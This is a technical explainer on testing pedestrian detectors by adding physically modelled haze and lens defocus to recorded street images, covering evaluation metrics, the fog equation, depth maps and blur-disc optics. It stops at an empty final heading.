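# Testing pedestrian detectors by adding haze and defocus to recorded street images

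## Pedestrian detectors, street recordings and physical perturbations

A pedestrian detector is a program that takes a camera image and returns boxes around the people in it, each with a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, mobile robots and surveillance cameras use such programs. Developers mostly test them on street images recorded in good weather, so a good result does not show how well the same detector would work in haze or with an out-of-focus lens. Developers can test this without waiting for bad weather by computing how the recorded images would have looked with haze or defocus, then running the detector on the altered images.

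### Boxes, scores and errors

The box is an upright rectangle, defined by its position, width and height in pixels. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. It is safest to use the score to rank boxes from most to least likely to be right, because a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the box holds a person.

To judge a detector's boxes, evaluators compare them with labels, which are boxes that human annotators have drawn around the people in the same image. The two almost never match to the pixel, so evaluators usually measure their intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. For example, a label might be 40 pixels wide and 80 high, the size that *CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) gives for most people in the older Caltech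 pedestrian dataset. If a detector's box of the same size is 10 pixels too far to the left, the two boxes share 2,400 of the 4,000 pixels they cover together, so the value is 0.6. At 14 pixels, it drops to 0.48. The customary minimum for pedestrians is 0.5, so the first box counts as a hit and the second does not.

Each labelled person can be matched to only one detected box. In *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun match labels and boxes in decreasing order of overlap and count any further box on an already matched person as a false positive. A box that matches nobody is also a false positive, and a person without a matching box is a miss. For CityPersons, Zhang and colleagues had annotators mark posters, statues, mannequins and reflections as regions to ignore, so detections there don't count as false positives.

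All of this depends on the score threshold, because the evaluator discards boxes that score below it. Suppose 100 images contain 200 people. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector finds 160 of them and puts 20 boxes where there is nobody. At 0.2, it finds 176 but produces 90 false boxes. Which threshold is better depends on how the detector is used. A car that brakes for every box needs few false ones, while a system that only warns the driver might tolerate more.

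Two numbers describe each setting. The miss rate is the number of missed people divided by the number of labelled people, and false positives per image is the number of false boxes divided by the number of images. In the example, the detector moves from a miss rate of 20% at 0.2 false positives per image to 12% at 0.9. The EuroCity Persons website defines both numbers as functions of the threshold and plots one against the other on logarithmic axes. *EuroCity Persons* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2019) introduced the underlying dataset, which contains more than 238,200 labelled people from 31 European cities.

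To rank detectors by a single figure, pedestrian researchers usually use the log-average miss rate, which averages the logarithm of the miss rate over the range from 0.01 to 1 false positives per image. With a camera that records 17 images a second, a detector would produce 17 false boxes every second at the upper end of this range and about one every six seconds at the lower end. Much of the range is therefore of little use for a car that has to act on each image by itself.

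The other common summary is average precision. Precision is the share of admitted boxes that are correct (89% at the first setting above, 66% at the second), and recall is the share of people found, or one minus the miss rate. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision tends to fall. Average precision is the mean precision over the full range of recall, so higher is better. Two versions share this name. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) scored one set of everyday photographs at the 50% overlap limit alone, and their street images with an average over limits from 50% to 95%. If a detector still finds a person in a blurred or hazy image but places the box less exactly, the averaged version falls, while the 50% version may not change.

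Evaluators also leave out people who are too small or too well hidden. The standard "reasonable" subset of CityPersons includes only people at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35% hidden. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the rules of a widely used German benchmark, ranks detectors on objects at least 25 pixels tall. A minimum height in pixels is in effect a maximum distance. KITTI's cameras spread a 90-degree field of view over 1,392 pixels, so a person 1.75 metres tall shrinks to 25 pixels at roughly 50 metres. Haze hides distant people first, and a size limit can exclude them from the score.

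Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection*, compared the detectors of their day in one framework because differing datasets and protocols had made direct comparison difficult. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) observed in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* that all the major urban benchmarks scored detectors by box overlap in single images. This method is convenient and keeps the result independent of any particular vehicle, but it is a poor measure of danger. A person missed in one image still counts as a miss even if the detector finds them in the next, a seventeenth of a second later.

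### What the street recordings contain

Cityscapes matters most here because it supplies both the images and the distances that realistic haze requires. Cordts, Omran and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, drove through 50 cities, most of them in Germany, over several months of spring, summer and autumn. They chose 5,000 images from 27 of the cities, had annotators precisely outline every object, and split the images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. They recorded with two cameras 22 centimetres apart. A near object shifts more between the two views than a far one, so a program can use the shift to compute a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to the surface seen at each pixel.

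The Cityscapes outlines follow only the visible part of a person, so Zhang and colleagues created CityPersons, which adds whole-body boxes to the same 5,000 images. Annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet, and software built a box of fixed proportions around it. CityPersons labels 35,016 people, about seven per image. (Its table lists 1,575 test images, but the total is 5,000 only with the 1,525 that Cordts and colleagues give.) The organisers withhold the test labels, so outside researchers who want to score detectors on altered images generally use the 500 validation images, which contain 3,938 people in three cities. That sample is modest, and one percentage point of miss rate is at most 39 people.

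KITTI is older and narrower. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it in and around Karlsruhe, in daytime, on five dates between 26 September and 3 October 2011 (*Vision meets Robotics*). The object benchmark has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images with 80,256 labelled objects, but these are mostly cars, and Zhang and colleagues counted only 0.8 people per training image. A laser scanner on the car's roof measured distances accurately, but not for every pixel. In KITTI's stereo benchmark, the measurements cover about half of the pixels, even with eleven successive scans merged.

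Neither collection was meant to cover bad weather. Cordts and colleagues deliberately avoided adverse conditions, such as heavy rain and snow, because they thought these needed their own datasets and techniques. Geiger and colleagues listed fog, rain and night as conditions for future recordings. Zhang and colleagues write that the CityPersons training images cover "various weather conditions", but weather can vary a lot even on dry days. Cordts and colleagues found that a program for labelling pixels scored 4.5 percentage points better on images taken at low temperatures, which they attributed to the softer light of cloudy autumn days, and 0.9 points worse in warm, sunny weather. If cloud cover alone can change a result that much, haze should be tested separately. The Cityscapes paper does not name fog among the conditions avoided, so the collection may include some misty images, but it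 has no labelled group of hazy images to test on.

The gap for defocus comes from the care both teams took with their equipment, calibrating the cameras daily or before each session. Calibration doesn't ensure focus, but teams this careful are unlikely to publish months of blurred recordings. Cameras on a car in its sixth year of service don't get the same care.

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues distinguish benchmarking, which ranks programs on a fixed set of images, from validation in the safety engineers' sense, which tries to show that a program does its job reliably even under difficult circumstances. Validation must therefore look for difficult cases, and they conclude that benchmark datasets are not suited to it. This seems right for haze and defocus, since a detector can lead the KITTI table without ever having been run on images with either.

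### Physical and adversarial perturbations

A physical perturbation is a change in the image that weather, optics or the sensor could cause. To list such changes, Zendel and colleagues used hazard and operability analysis, a procedure from the chemical industry. They followed light from its source through the air, onto objects and into the camera, and at each stage asked what would happen if some property were greater, smaller, absent or otherwise not as expected. After a year they had 947 entries. Their scheme assigns haze to the medium between object and camera, and defocus to the camera's optics. A detector that copes with both has therefore handled only two of the hundreds of hazards on the list.

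An attacker computes an adversarial perturbation pixel by pixel to make a particular model fail. For example, a detector might find a woman standing at a kerb with a score of 0.9. An attacker with access to the detector can work out which pixels to brighten and which to darken, each by an amount too slight for a person to notice, so that the score falls below the threshold. Haze makes the woman greyer and reduces the contrast of her outline, which may lower the score just as far, but anyone can see the change, and it would be the same whichever detector was running.

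Michaelis and colleagues use visibility to distinguish adversarial examples from other distortions. They describe adversarial examples as the extreme case, imperceptible to people yet able to fool a network, and visible distortions as a less extreme but far more common problem. Cause is probably a better criterion, because a very slight defocus can also be imperceptible even though it is physical. The cause also determines what a failure means. An adversarial failure shows that a bad input exists and that an attacker could find it. Haze occurs without an attacker, so how much a failure in haze matters depends on how often such haze occurs where the car drives.

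### The test from start to finish

The alternative to adding haze to existing images is to record streets in real haze. Michaelis and colleagues note that data for unusual weather is hard to get, and the images would then need labels. Cordts and colleagues spent more than an hour and a half on the exact labelling of each image, or over 7,500 hours for 5,000 images, though drawing only boxes takes less time. Even with enough money to collect and label the images, the people recorded on a hazy day would differ from those recorded on a clear one. They would stand at different distances, wear different clothes and be behind different cars, and any of these differences could cause a higher miss rate on the hazy day.

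Altering the recorded image avoids both problems. The tester starts with the recording, its labels and its depth map. Suppose the image shows a man crossing 15 metres ahead and a woman on the pavement at 40 metres. The tester chooses an augmentation, here meaning a computation that turns the recorded image into a test image, and a severity, which sets the strength of the effect. For haze, the severity could be how quickly the air removes light with each metre. In depth-aware augmentation, the program looks up each pixel's distance in the depth map and applies the effect for that distance, so haze fades the woman more than the man. Defocus also depends on distance, because a lens is sharp at only one distance at a time. Simpler programs use uniform augmentation, which needs no depth map and applies the same rule to every pixel.

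The tester then runs the unchanged detector on both versions. The man's score might fall from 0.97 to 0.93 and the woman's from 0.71 to 0.34. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector now misses the woman because of the haze. At 0.3 it still finds both people, but her score is close to the threshold, and the lower threshold will have let in more false boxes elsewhere. One image is little evidence, so the tester repeats this over hundreds of images and several severities, and compares miss rates, false positives or average precision between the clear and altered sets. Comparative measures, such as the ratio of the altered score to the original, are calculated from these results.

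The procedure takes little work because the original labels remain valid. Haze changes colours and contrast and defocus spreads edges, but neither moves a person within the image, as rotating or cropping it would. Michaelis and colleagues applied 15 kinds of alteration, at five severities each, to images including the 500 in the Cityscapes validation set. This produced 37,500 altered Cityscapes images without anyone drawing new boxes. Each altered image shows the same people in the same places as its original, so the tester can attribute any change in the detector's boxes to the alteration.

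Testers must keep the alterations used in the test out of the detector's training. Developers often add altered images to the training data (training augmentation), and if a detector was trained on the same haze used in the test, the test no longer measures how well it handles new conditions. Michaelis and colleagues therefore reserve their 15 alterations for the final test and provide four others for checks during development.

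Labels can also become unfair while remaining correct. In thick enough haze, the label for the woman at 40 metres is still in the right place, but too little light from her reaches the camera for any program to find her in the image. Even in clear weather, KITTI's organisers report, people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes in the hardest category. At high severities, people whom no detector could find account for a growing share of the measured loss. Missing them is just as dangerous for them, but it doesn't help someone choose between two detectors, because it counts equally against both.

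## Adding haze to a recorded image

Particles in haze scatter some of an object's light away from the camera, which dims the object, and scatter daylight towards the camera, which veils it. Both effects grow with distance, so the program needs the depth map. It then calculates the new value of every pixel from one short equation.

### The equation for a hazy pixel

Light travelling from a woman's coat to the camera passes through hazy air. Each thin slice of that air removes a share of the light equal to the slice's thickness times β, the attenuation coefficient. At β = 0.02 per metre, a slice 10 centimetres thick removes 0.2%. The slice also scatters daylight toward the camera. If the haze is equally dense and lit everywhere, the slice adds light equal to its thickness times β times A, the airlight, which is the brightness that haze of unlimited depth would have.

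Loss and gain together change the brightness I of the light by β(A − I) per metre. Light darker than A becomes brighter, light brighter than A becomes darker, and either way the gap to A shrinks by the same proportion in every metre. After d metres, the gap is exp(−β·d) times its original size. With R for the brightness of the coat in clear air, this gives

I = R·t + A·(1 − t), where t = exp(−β·d).

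The transmission t is the share of the coat's light that reaches the camera. R·t is the coat's remaining light, and A·(1 − t) is the veil. For a surface right in front of the lens, t is 1 and the pixel keeps its value. For a surface very far away, t is almost 0 and the pixel takes the colour of the haze. In a colour image, the program applies the equation separately to the red, green and blue values, usually with the same t but a separate A for each.

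This equation is the standard model for daytime fog. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool used it to build Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the Cityscapes street images with computed fog.

### Visibility, haze and fog

Weather services report visibility in metres rather than as β. The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* defines an objective measure of visibility, the meteorological optical range, as the length of air that reduces a beam of lamplight to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−β·d) to 0.05 gives d = 2.996/β, or about 3/β, so visibility is about 150 metres at β = 0.02 per metre.

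The 5% figure comes from human eyesight. Koschmieder showed in 1924 that an object's contrast with the horizon sky is multiplied by t, provided that the light along the path is uniform. A black object starts with a contrast of 1, so at the visibility distance it has 0.05 left, which WMO assumes is the least an observer needs to recognise it. Koschmieder proposed 0.02, which would give the same fog a visibility of 196 metres. The other thresholds in the guide, from 0.0077 to 0.2, would give between 243 and 80 metres. Reporting β avoids this ambiguity. A visibility of 150 metres also doesn't mean that a detector should find people at 149 metres, because a person in front of a building starts with much less contrast than a black object against the sky.

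WMO defines haze as extremely small, dry particles, and *Fog*, an entry in its cloud atlas, describes fog as tiny water droplets. Under the international definition in the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology, fog also reduces visibility below 1 kilometre, which corresponds to a β of at least 0.003 per metre. Haze is usually thinner. However, the *User's Guide* for the PWD22, an automatic visibility sensor, gives one code for haze, smoke, dust or sand with a visibility of 1 to 10 kilometres and another for the same particles below 1 kilometre, so visibility alone does not distinguish haze from fog. UNDRR, the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction, distinguishes fog by its grey colour and a relative humidity near 100%.

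Ordinary haze hardly matters for pedestrian detection. At a visibility of 10 kilometres, a person 50 metres away loses 1.5% of their contrast. The haze that testers add is therefore mostly fog in the meteorologist's sense. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, part of a current toolkit for robustness tests, uses the same function for haze, fog, mist and light snow. Sakaridis and colleagues justify using one equation for haze and fog because the physics is essentially the same. The two differ in colour, however. Dry haze makes distant bright objects look yellowish or reddish and dark ones bluish, so a faithful simulation would need a different β for each colour, while a single β is better suited to grey fog.

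### A dark coat at 50 metres and at 20

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, a coat is 0.2, the wall just behind it is 0.5, and the airlight is 0.8. In clear air, coat and wall differ by 0.30. At β = 0.02 and a distance of 50 metres, t is exp(−1), or 0.37. The coat becomes 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.58, and the wall becomes 0.5 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.69. They now differ by 0.11, which is the original 0.30 times t, because the airlight adds the same amount to both.

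At 20 metres, t is 0.67. The coat is at 0.40 and the wall at 0.60, so two thirds of the original difference remains. The person at 50 metres also covers only about a sixth as many pixels as the person at 20 metres. Distant people therefore vanish first, because they cover fewer pixels and haze removes more of their contrast.

| β (per metre) | Visibility | Coat–wall difference at 20 m | Coat–wall difference at 50 m |
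|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | unlimited | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.003 | 1,000 m | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In most street scenes, though, the background is farther away than the person. With β kept at 0.02, if the coat stays at 20 metres and the wall moves back to 80, the coat is still 0.40 but the wall rises to 0.74. The difference grows to 0.34, which is more than in clear air. A light coat of 0.7 is 0.20 brighter than the wall in clear air, but in this haze it comes to 0.73 against the wall's 0.74, so its wearer almost disappears at only 20 metres. Whether haze hides a person therefore depends on their clothes and background as well as their distance.

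### From two camera views to a distance

The Cityscapes depth maps come from the shift between the two camera views. A point Z metres ahead of the left camera and X metres to its right appears f·X/Z pixels from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. The right camera is b metres to the right of the left one, so it records the point at f·(X − b)/Z. The shift, called the disparity, is f·b/Z, so dividing f·b by the disparity gives the depth Z. With the cameras 22 centimetres apart and a focal length of, say, 2,200 pixels, a person at 20 metres has a disparity of 24 pixels and a person at 50 metres has just under 10.

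A matching error of one pixel thus changes the estimated distance to the nearer person by less than a metre and to the farther one by 5 or 6 metres. At β = 0.02, an error of 6 metres changes the hazy value of the distant coat by only about 0.02. The larger problem is pixels where matching fails completely, and Sakaridis and colleagues found large holes and severe errors in the Cityscapes depth maps. Some holes are unavoidable because a person near the camera hides a strip of background from one of the two lenses. That strip, which runs directly along the person's outline, has no match in the other view.

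To repair the maps, Sakaridis and colleagues first compared each pixel's colour with that of its supposed match, and discarded the depth if the two differed by more than 12 steps out of 255. They then divided the image into about 2,000 patches of similar colour (superpixels) and treated each patch as flat. If at least 60% of a patch's pixels had a valid depth, they fitted a plane to those depths, ignoring values that disagreed with the majority. If a patch had too few valid depths, they gave it the plane of a nearby reliable patch of similar colour. They used the planes to fill the holes and to replace any measured depths that differed from them by more than 50 metres.

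A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so each patch has about a thousand, roughly as many as the box around a person 50 pixels tall. Treating a distant person as flat does no harm, but if a grey coat and the grey wall behind it end up in one patch, both get the same plane and so nearly the same haze.

The next step, converting depth to distance from the camera, is easy to forget. A depth map records how far away each surface is along the camera's axis, but light from the side of the scene travels a longer, slanting path. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference. At the edge of a 90-degree view like KITTI's, a person at a depth of 50 metres is 71 metres away, and t at β = 0.02 is 0.24 instead of 0.37. A program that skips the conversion makes the haze too thin at the sides, where people step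 off the pavement. Sakaridis and colleagues made the conversion, computed t for every pixel, and smoothed the result with a guided filter, which averages neighbouring values but is designed to preserve the edges in the colour image.

### Airlight and the choice of images

The program also needs a value for A before it can blend. Sakaridis and colleagues took their method for estimating it from research on removing haze from photographs. Most surfaces in a clear image are dark in at least one of the three colours, so a region that is bright in all three is probably sky. The program picks a pixel from such a region and uses its colour as the airlight for the whole image.

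The program sometimes takes the haze colour from a pixel outside the sky, and in a few Cityscapes images no sky is visible at all. If it picks a sunlit white van, the haze becomes too bright and every distant surface fades towards the van's colour. Even a sky pixel can give the wrong colour. Hahner and colleagues found that under a cloudless sky their program picked a blue pixel and produced bluish fog, though a single cloud in the picture was enough to prevent this.

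Sunshine is a more common problem. Most Cityscapes images show a clear sky, and their sharp shadows remain under the computed fog, whereas real fog would have scattered the sunlight and softened them. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore selected images with an overcast sky and an airlight pixel that was actually in the sky. Of the 3,475 images with exact outlines, 550 met both conditions, only 52 of them from the validation set. At the average of about eight people per image, those 52 images contain about 400 people. A tester has to choose between this small sample with plausible light and all 500 validation images, many of which show fog in bright sunshine.

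Sakaridis and colleagues added fog at five densities, with β at 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. Even the thinnest, with a visibility of 600 metres, counts as fog by the international definition. The middle of this range is probably the most informative for testing pedestrian detectors. At 0.005, a person 50 metres away keeps more than three quarters of their contrast, and at 0.06 they keep 5%, which may be too little for any detector.

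### Halos around people

Depth errors do the most damage at a person's outline. In the earlier example of a dark coat at 20 metres and a wall at 80 metres, correct depths give the coat a value of 0.40 and the wall 0.74. If a strip of wall beside the coat is wrongly given the person's distance, its value is 0.60, and the person gets a dark rim. If the edge of the coat is given the wall's distance instead, its value is 0.68, and the body looks smaller, with a pale fringe around it. Real haze produces neither effect. A detector may miss the person because the sharp edge is gone, or it may find them more easily because the rim traces a second outline around the body. In the second case, the test would overstate the detector's performance.

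Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues (2019), in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data*, traced part of the problem to the guided filter. It transfers every structure in the colour image to the transmission map, even those unrelated to distance, so a striped jacket can end up with stripes of thicker and thinner haze. Their replacement also averages t over neighbouring pixels, but gives more weight to neighbours with a similar colour or in the same labelled object. The labels separate one person from the next, and the colours correct for outlines that annotators drew slightly off. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, generally keeps the edges between near and far objects better. But the method needs an outline of every object, so it does not work for datasets that have only boxes.

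There is some evidence that networks respond to such flaws. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a pixel-labeling network on street images with added fog, then tested it on photographs of real fog. It scored 36.2% when they filled holes in the depth maps by copying the nearest valid depth, 36.8% when they fitted planes instead, and 37.8% when they also applied the guided filter. The streets and the network were the same each time, so the cleaner haze probably explains the gain. But the difference is small, comes from one network, and concerns training rather than testing.

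A tester can check whether a detector is affected by the edges of the haze by running it on Foggy Cityscapes and Foggy Cityscapes-DBF at the same β. The two datasets differ only in the final filter, so any person the detector finds in one version and misses in the other is a sign that the edges affect it.

### Haze without distances

Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) had stereo data for their tests of person detectors in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, so they could compute haze in a similar way. Many testers have only single photographs and use uniform augmentation instead. *DeepCert* (2021), a method for verifying image classifiers, uses the simplest form, which blends one haze colour into the whole image. The haze density ranges from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which turns it into a single flat colour.

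The overlay uses the same equation with one value of t for every pixel, as if the whole street stood at a single distance. An overlay density of 0.63 would be right for people 50 metres away at β = 0.02, but it would fade a person at 10 metres just as much. In real fog with that β, the nearer person would keep 82% of their contrast. The overlay also weakens every difference in the image equally, so it cannot produce silhouettes. The light coat that almost disappeared in front of the distant wall would still differ from it by 0.07 under the overlay.

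The best-known uniform fog comes from Common Corruptions, the set of alterations used in the ImageNet-C benchmark for image classifiers. It is a random cloudy pattern that covers the image regardless of distance. Michaelis and colleagues took their 15 alterations from this set, so the fog in their street images also does not vary with distance. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) proposed a depth-aware replacement based on the standard equation. They used a second network to predict depth for photographs without measured distances.

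*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) still uses uniform fog to test models that answer questions about driving scenes. The program generates a smooth random mask with values from 0 to 1 and mixes it into the image at an opacity between 0.4 and 0.8. The mask creates patches, which real fog can have, but their position does not depend on the scene. Where the mask is near 0, the program mixes in black instead of pale haze. At an opacity of 0.6 and a mask value of 0.2, the brightness of the wall in the example falls from 0.50 to 0.32, while daylight fog would have raised it.

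The results are also hard to translate into weather. An opacity between 0.4 and 0.8 leaves 60% to 20% of the contrast between neighbouring surfaces. In the same image, this corresponds to a visibility of about 290 to 90 metres for a person 50 metres away, but 29 to 9 metres for a person 5 metres away. With this fog added, NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-1.5-10B answered 45.5% of one set of questions correctly, the same as on the clear images. That may be reassuring, but no one can say at what visibilities it holds.

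Other severity scales have a similar weakness. Kar and colleagues set the strength of their fog so that the altered images were, on average, as similar to the originals as images with the older uniform fog. This allows a fair comparison between the two kinds of fog, but it does not set a specific visibility. In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested programs that build a map of the road from several cameras, and chose severity levels to avoid an excessive loss of performance. NRTK's shortest example applies a factor of 1.0, "medium haze", to an image without a depth map. The developers recommend the function for early screening and do not claim that it fully models atmospheric physics. Uniform fog in general is reasonable for screening because it can show that a detector is sensitive to low contrast, but it cannot show at what distance the detector will stop detecting a pedestrian.

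### What the equation leaves out

Even with perfect distances, the computed image differs from a photograph taken in fog. The equation uses one β for the whole scene, but real fog is often patchy. If the first 25 metres of air are clear and the next 25 have a β of 0.02, a person at 50 metres keeps 61% of their contrast, compared with 37% if β is 0.02 all the way. Fog can also lie below head height, so that a person's legs fade while their head stays clear. Sakaridis and colleagues acknowledge that even fog is a strong assumption, but argue that the images are still good stand-ins for real fog if the transmission map is accurate. This seems reasonable for average scores, but less so for a detector that relies on seeing legs.

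The equation also treats scattered light as lost. In dense fog, some of that light scatters again and enters the lens from a slightly different direction. This multiple scattering blurs outlines and puts a glow around lamps. A computed image has fainter edges than the clear original, but they are just as sharp, so pedestrians are probably easier to detect in it than in real dense fog.

The model fails more seriously at night because it uses one airlight for the whole image. A car's headlights brighten nearby fog much more than distant fog, so the veil no longer has a constant colour. Their light also passes through the fog twice, on the way to the pedestrian and back. At 50 metres and β = 0.02, this leaves 14% of the light instead of 37%. A street lamp's light fades with the square of the distance as well as through the fog, and whether an observer can see the lamp depends on the other lights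 around it. Adding daytime haze to a night recording therefore tests a detector in a condition that does not occur.

In real fog, the camera's automatic exposure would also usually have let in less light because the scene was pale. This would have darkened the image and changed the values the detector receives, but the recording has the exposure for a clear day. The noise would differ too. Suppose the sensor noise in the recording is 0.02, a fifteenth of the difference between coat and wall. The program multiplies both by t, so their ratio stays the same after blending. In real fog, the sensor adds its noise after the fog has reduced the contrast, so at 50 metres the difference of 0.11 would be only five or six times the noise. The computed image therefore has too little noise, which again makes detection easier.

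The last error comes from how image files store brightness. The equation holds for amounts of light, but most files contain gamma-encoded values, which give more of the scale to dark tones. With a typical encoding, a stored value of 0.5 stands for about 22% of the maximum light. If 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are stored values, a program should convert them to light, blend them, then encode the result. At 50 metres and β = 0.02, this gives 0.66 for the coat and 0.71 for the wall, a difference of 0.05. Blending the stored values directly gives a difference of 0.11, about the correct result for a person at 20 metres. A tester who skips the conversion could conclude that a detector finds people at 50 metres in fog that would hide them at a much shorter distance.

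## Adding defocus to a recorded image

A lens in focus brings the light from each point in the scene to a single point on the sensor. An out-of-focus lens spreads that light over a small disc, so edges soften and fine details merge. To add defocus to a recorded image, a program calculates the disc's width for each part of the scene and spreads the recorded light over a disc of that width. The width depends on distance, but for the lenses with short focal lengths on many cars, it depends on distance far less than haze does.

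### Why a fixed lens loses focus

Driver-assistance cameras typically have a fixed focus, according to *Long-Range, High-Resolution Camera Optical Design for Assisted and Autonomous Driving* (Sahin, 2019). The manufacturer places the sensor where the image is sharpest at the design temperature, and no motor adjusts its position later.

A tiny shift in the sensor's position can greatly change the distance at which a camera focuses. A thin lens with a focal length of 6 mm forms a sharp image of a distant object 6 mm behind itself. For an object 10 metres away, the image forms 3.6 micrometres (µm) farther back. Moving the sensor another 33 µm back, about a third of the thickness of a sheet of paper, changes the focus distance from 10 metres to 1 metre.

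A focus error can arise in the factory. *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) describes how cost pressure in the mass production of car cameras leads to compromises in optical quality. Manufacturers test each finished camera and scrap those outside the limits, losing all the work on them. Tighter limits are therefore more expensive, and a camera just inside the limits still goes into a car.

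Temperature changes can shift a camera's focus after it has been set. Sahin gives the expansion of aluminium as 24 millionths of its length per degree, while the focal length of a single lens made of a common glass grows by only about 4 millionths. If an aluminium tube held one such 6 mm lens in front of the sensor, focused at 10 metres, warming it by 60 degrees would leave the sensor about 7 µm too far back and move the focus to about 3.3 metres. Cooling it by 60 degrees would bring the sensor too close to the lens for objects at any distance to be sharp.

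Lens designers counter this by choosing glasses whose changes cancel out the expansion of the tube. Sahin's two designs, evaluated in optical software, keep their contrast high from −40 to 100 °C. Real cameras may do worse. In a test presented at AutoSens, a conference on vehicle sensors, a fixed-focus camera lost sharpness at the extremes of a −40 to 120 °C range, while an autofocus camera with the same lens and sensor stayed sharper. The abstract seems written to promote the autofocus camera, but the result is consistent with the physics.

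There is less evidence on vibration. *OCAMS* (2017), an account of the cameras on the OSIRIS-REx asteroid probe, reports that the focus of one camera shifted after a vibration test. That camera has a motor to correct its focus and a very different design from a car camera's, so the size of the shift is a poor guide to what would happen in a car. Still, years of driving on rough roads could plausibly shift a car camera's focus too.

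### The circle of confusion

Light from one point in the scene fills the lens opening, then narrows in a cone to a tip. If the sensor is in front of the tip or behind it, the light forms a disc on the sensor, called the circle of confusion. By similar triangles, the disc's diameter equals the diameter of the opening times the distance between the tip and the sensor, divided by the distance from the lens to the tip.

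The opening has a diameter of f/N, where f is the focal length and N the f-number. A thin lens also obeys 1/f = 1/(object distance) + 1/(image distance), which gives the positions of the tip and the sensor. Putting these together gives

c = (f²/N) · |d − s| / (d · (s − f)).

Here c is the diameter of the disc on the sensor, d is the distance of the object, and s is the distance at which the lens is in focus. All lengths must be in the same unit. The diameter c is zero when d = s. As d becomes very large, |d − s|/d approaches 1 and c approaches f²/(N·(s − f)). At other distances, c is |1 − s/d| times that limit.

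A lens with f = 6 mm and N = 1.8 has an f²/N of 20 mm². If it is focused at 10 metres in front of a sensor with 3 µm pixels, the blur disc for a person at 30 metres is 20 × 20,000 / (30,000 × 9,994) = 0.0013 mm (1.3 µm) across, less than half a pixel. Diffraction would spread green light over about 2.4 µm even in a perfect lens with this opening, so this much defocus hardly matters.

If the camera is wrongly focused at 1 metre, each point on a person about 30 metres away blurs into a disc 0.0194 mm across, or about 6.5 pixels. At that distance, a person 1.7 metres tall is 113 pixels tall in the image. At 60 metres, the disc is 6.6 pixels across and the person is 57 pixels tall.

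| Distance | Height of person | Disc, focus at 10 m | Disc, focus at 1 m | Disc as share of height, focus at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 680 px | 0.7 px | 5.4 px | 0.8% |
| 10 m | 340 px | 0 px | 6.0 px | 1.8% |
| 30 m | 113 px | 0.4 px | 6.5 px | 5.7% |
| 60 m | 57 px | 0.6 px | 6.6 px | 12% |
| 100 m | 34 px | 0.6 px | 6.6 px | 20% |

Beyond about 10 metres, the blur disc barely grows with distance, but it covers a larger share of the person. At 30 metres, a leg 12 centimetres wide spans 8 pixels, which is wider than the disc, so the middle of the leg keeps its full contrast with the background. At 60 metres, the leg spans 4 pixels, and even its middle keeps only about 73% of that contrast. Defocus therefore degrades distant people most, as haze does, but with defocus the only reason is that they are smaller in the image.

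*Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2023) treats all objects beyond the hyperfocal distance as equally blurred when the lens is correctly focused. The hyperfocal distance is the nearest distance at which a lens can focus while keeping very distant objects acceptably sharp. The paper puts it at several metres for car lenses, and it is 6.7 metres for the example lens if one pixel of blur is acceptable. When a lens focuses too near, the blur disc is within 10% of its maximum size for objects more than ten times as far away as the focus.

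A tester simulating this fault can therefore blur the whole image with one disc and make little error for people beyond 10 metres. This also works if the sensor is too close to the lens. Nothing is then in focus, s in the formula is negative, and the absolute value applies to the whole fraction. If the sensor is 36 µm closer to the lens than the sharp image of a very distant object, the disc is 7.4 pixels at 10 metres and 6.9 at 30. Haze can't be simulated with one setting for the whole image, because contrast keeps falling with distance. At β = 0.02 per metre, a person keeps 55% of their contrast at 30 metres and 30% at 60.

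A tester needs to convert the blur's width in pixels before applying it to another camera's images. The example lens has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, but the focal length of KITTI's cameras is about 700 pixels. In a KITTI image, the person at 30 metres is therefore only about 40 pixels tall, and the same fault should spread a point over about 2.3 pixels. Using 6.5 pixels would make the fault nearly three times too strong.

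### Long lenses and near objects

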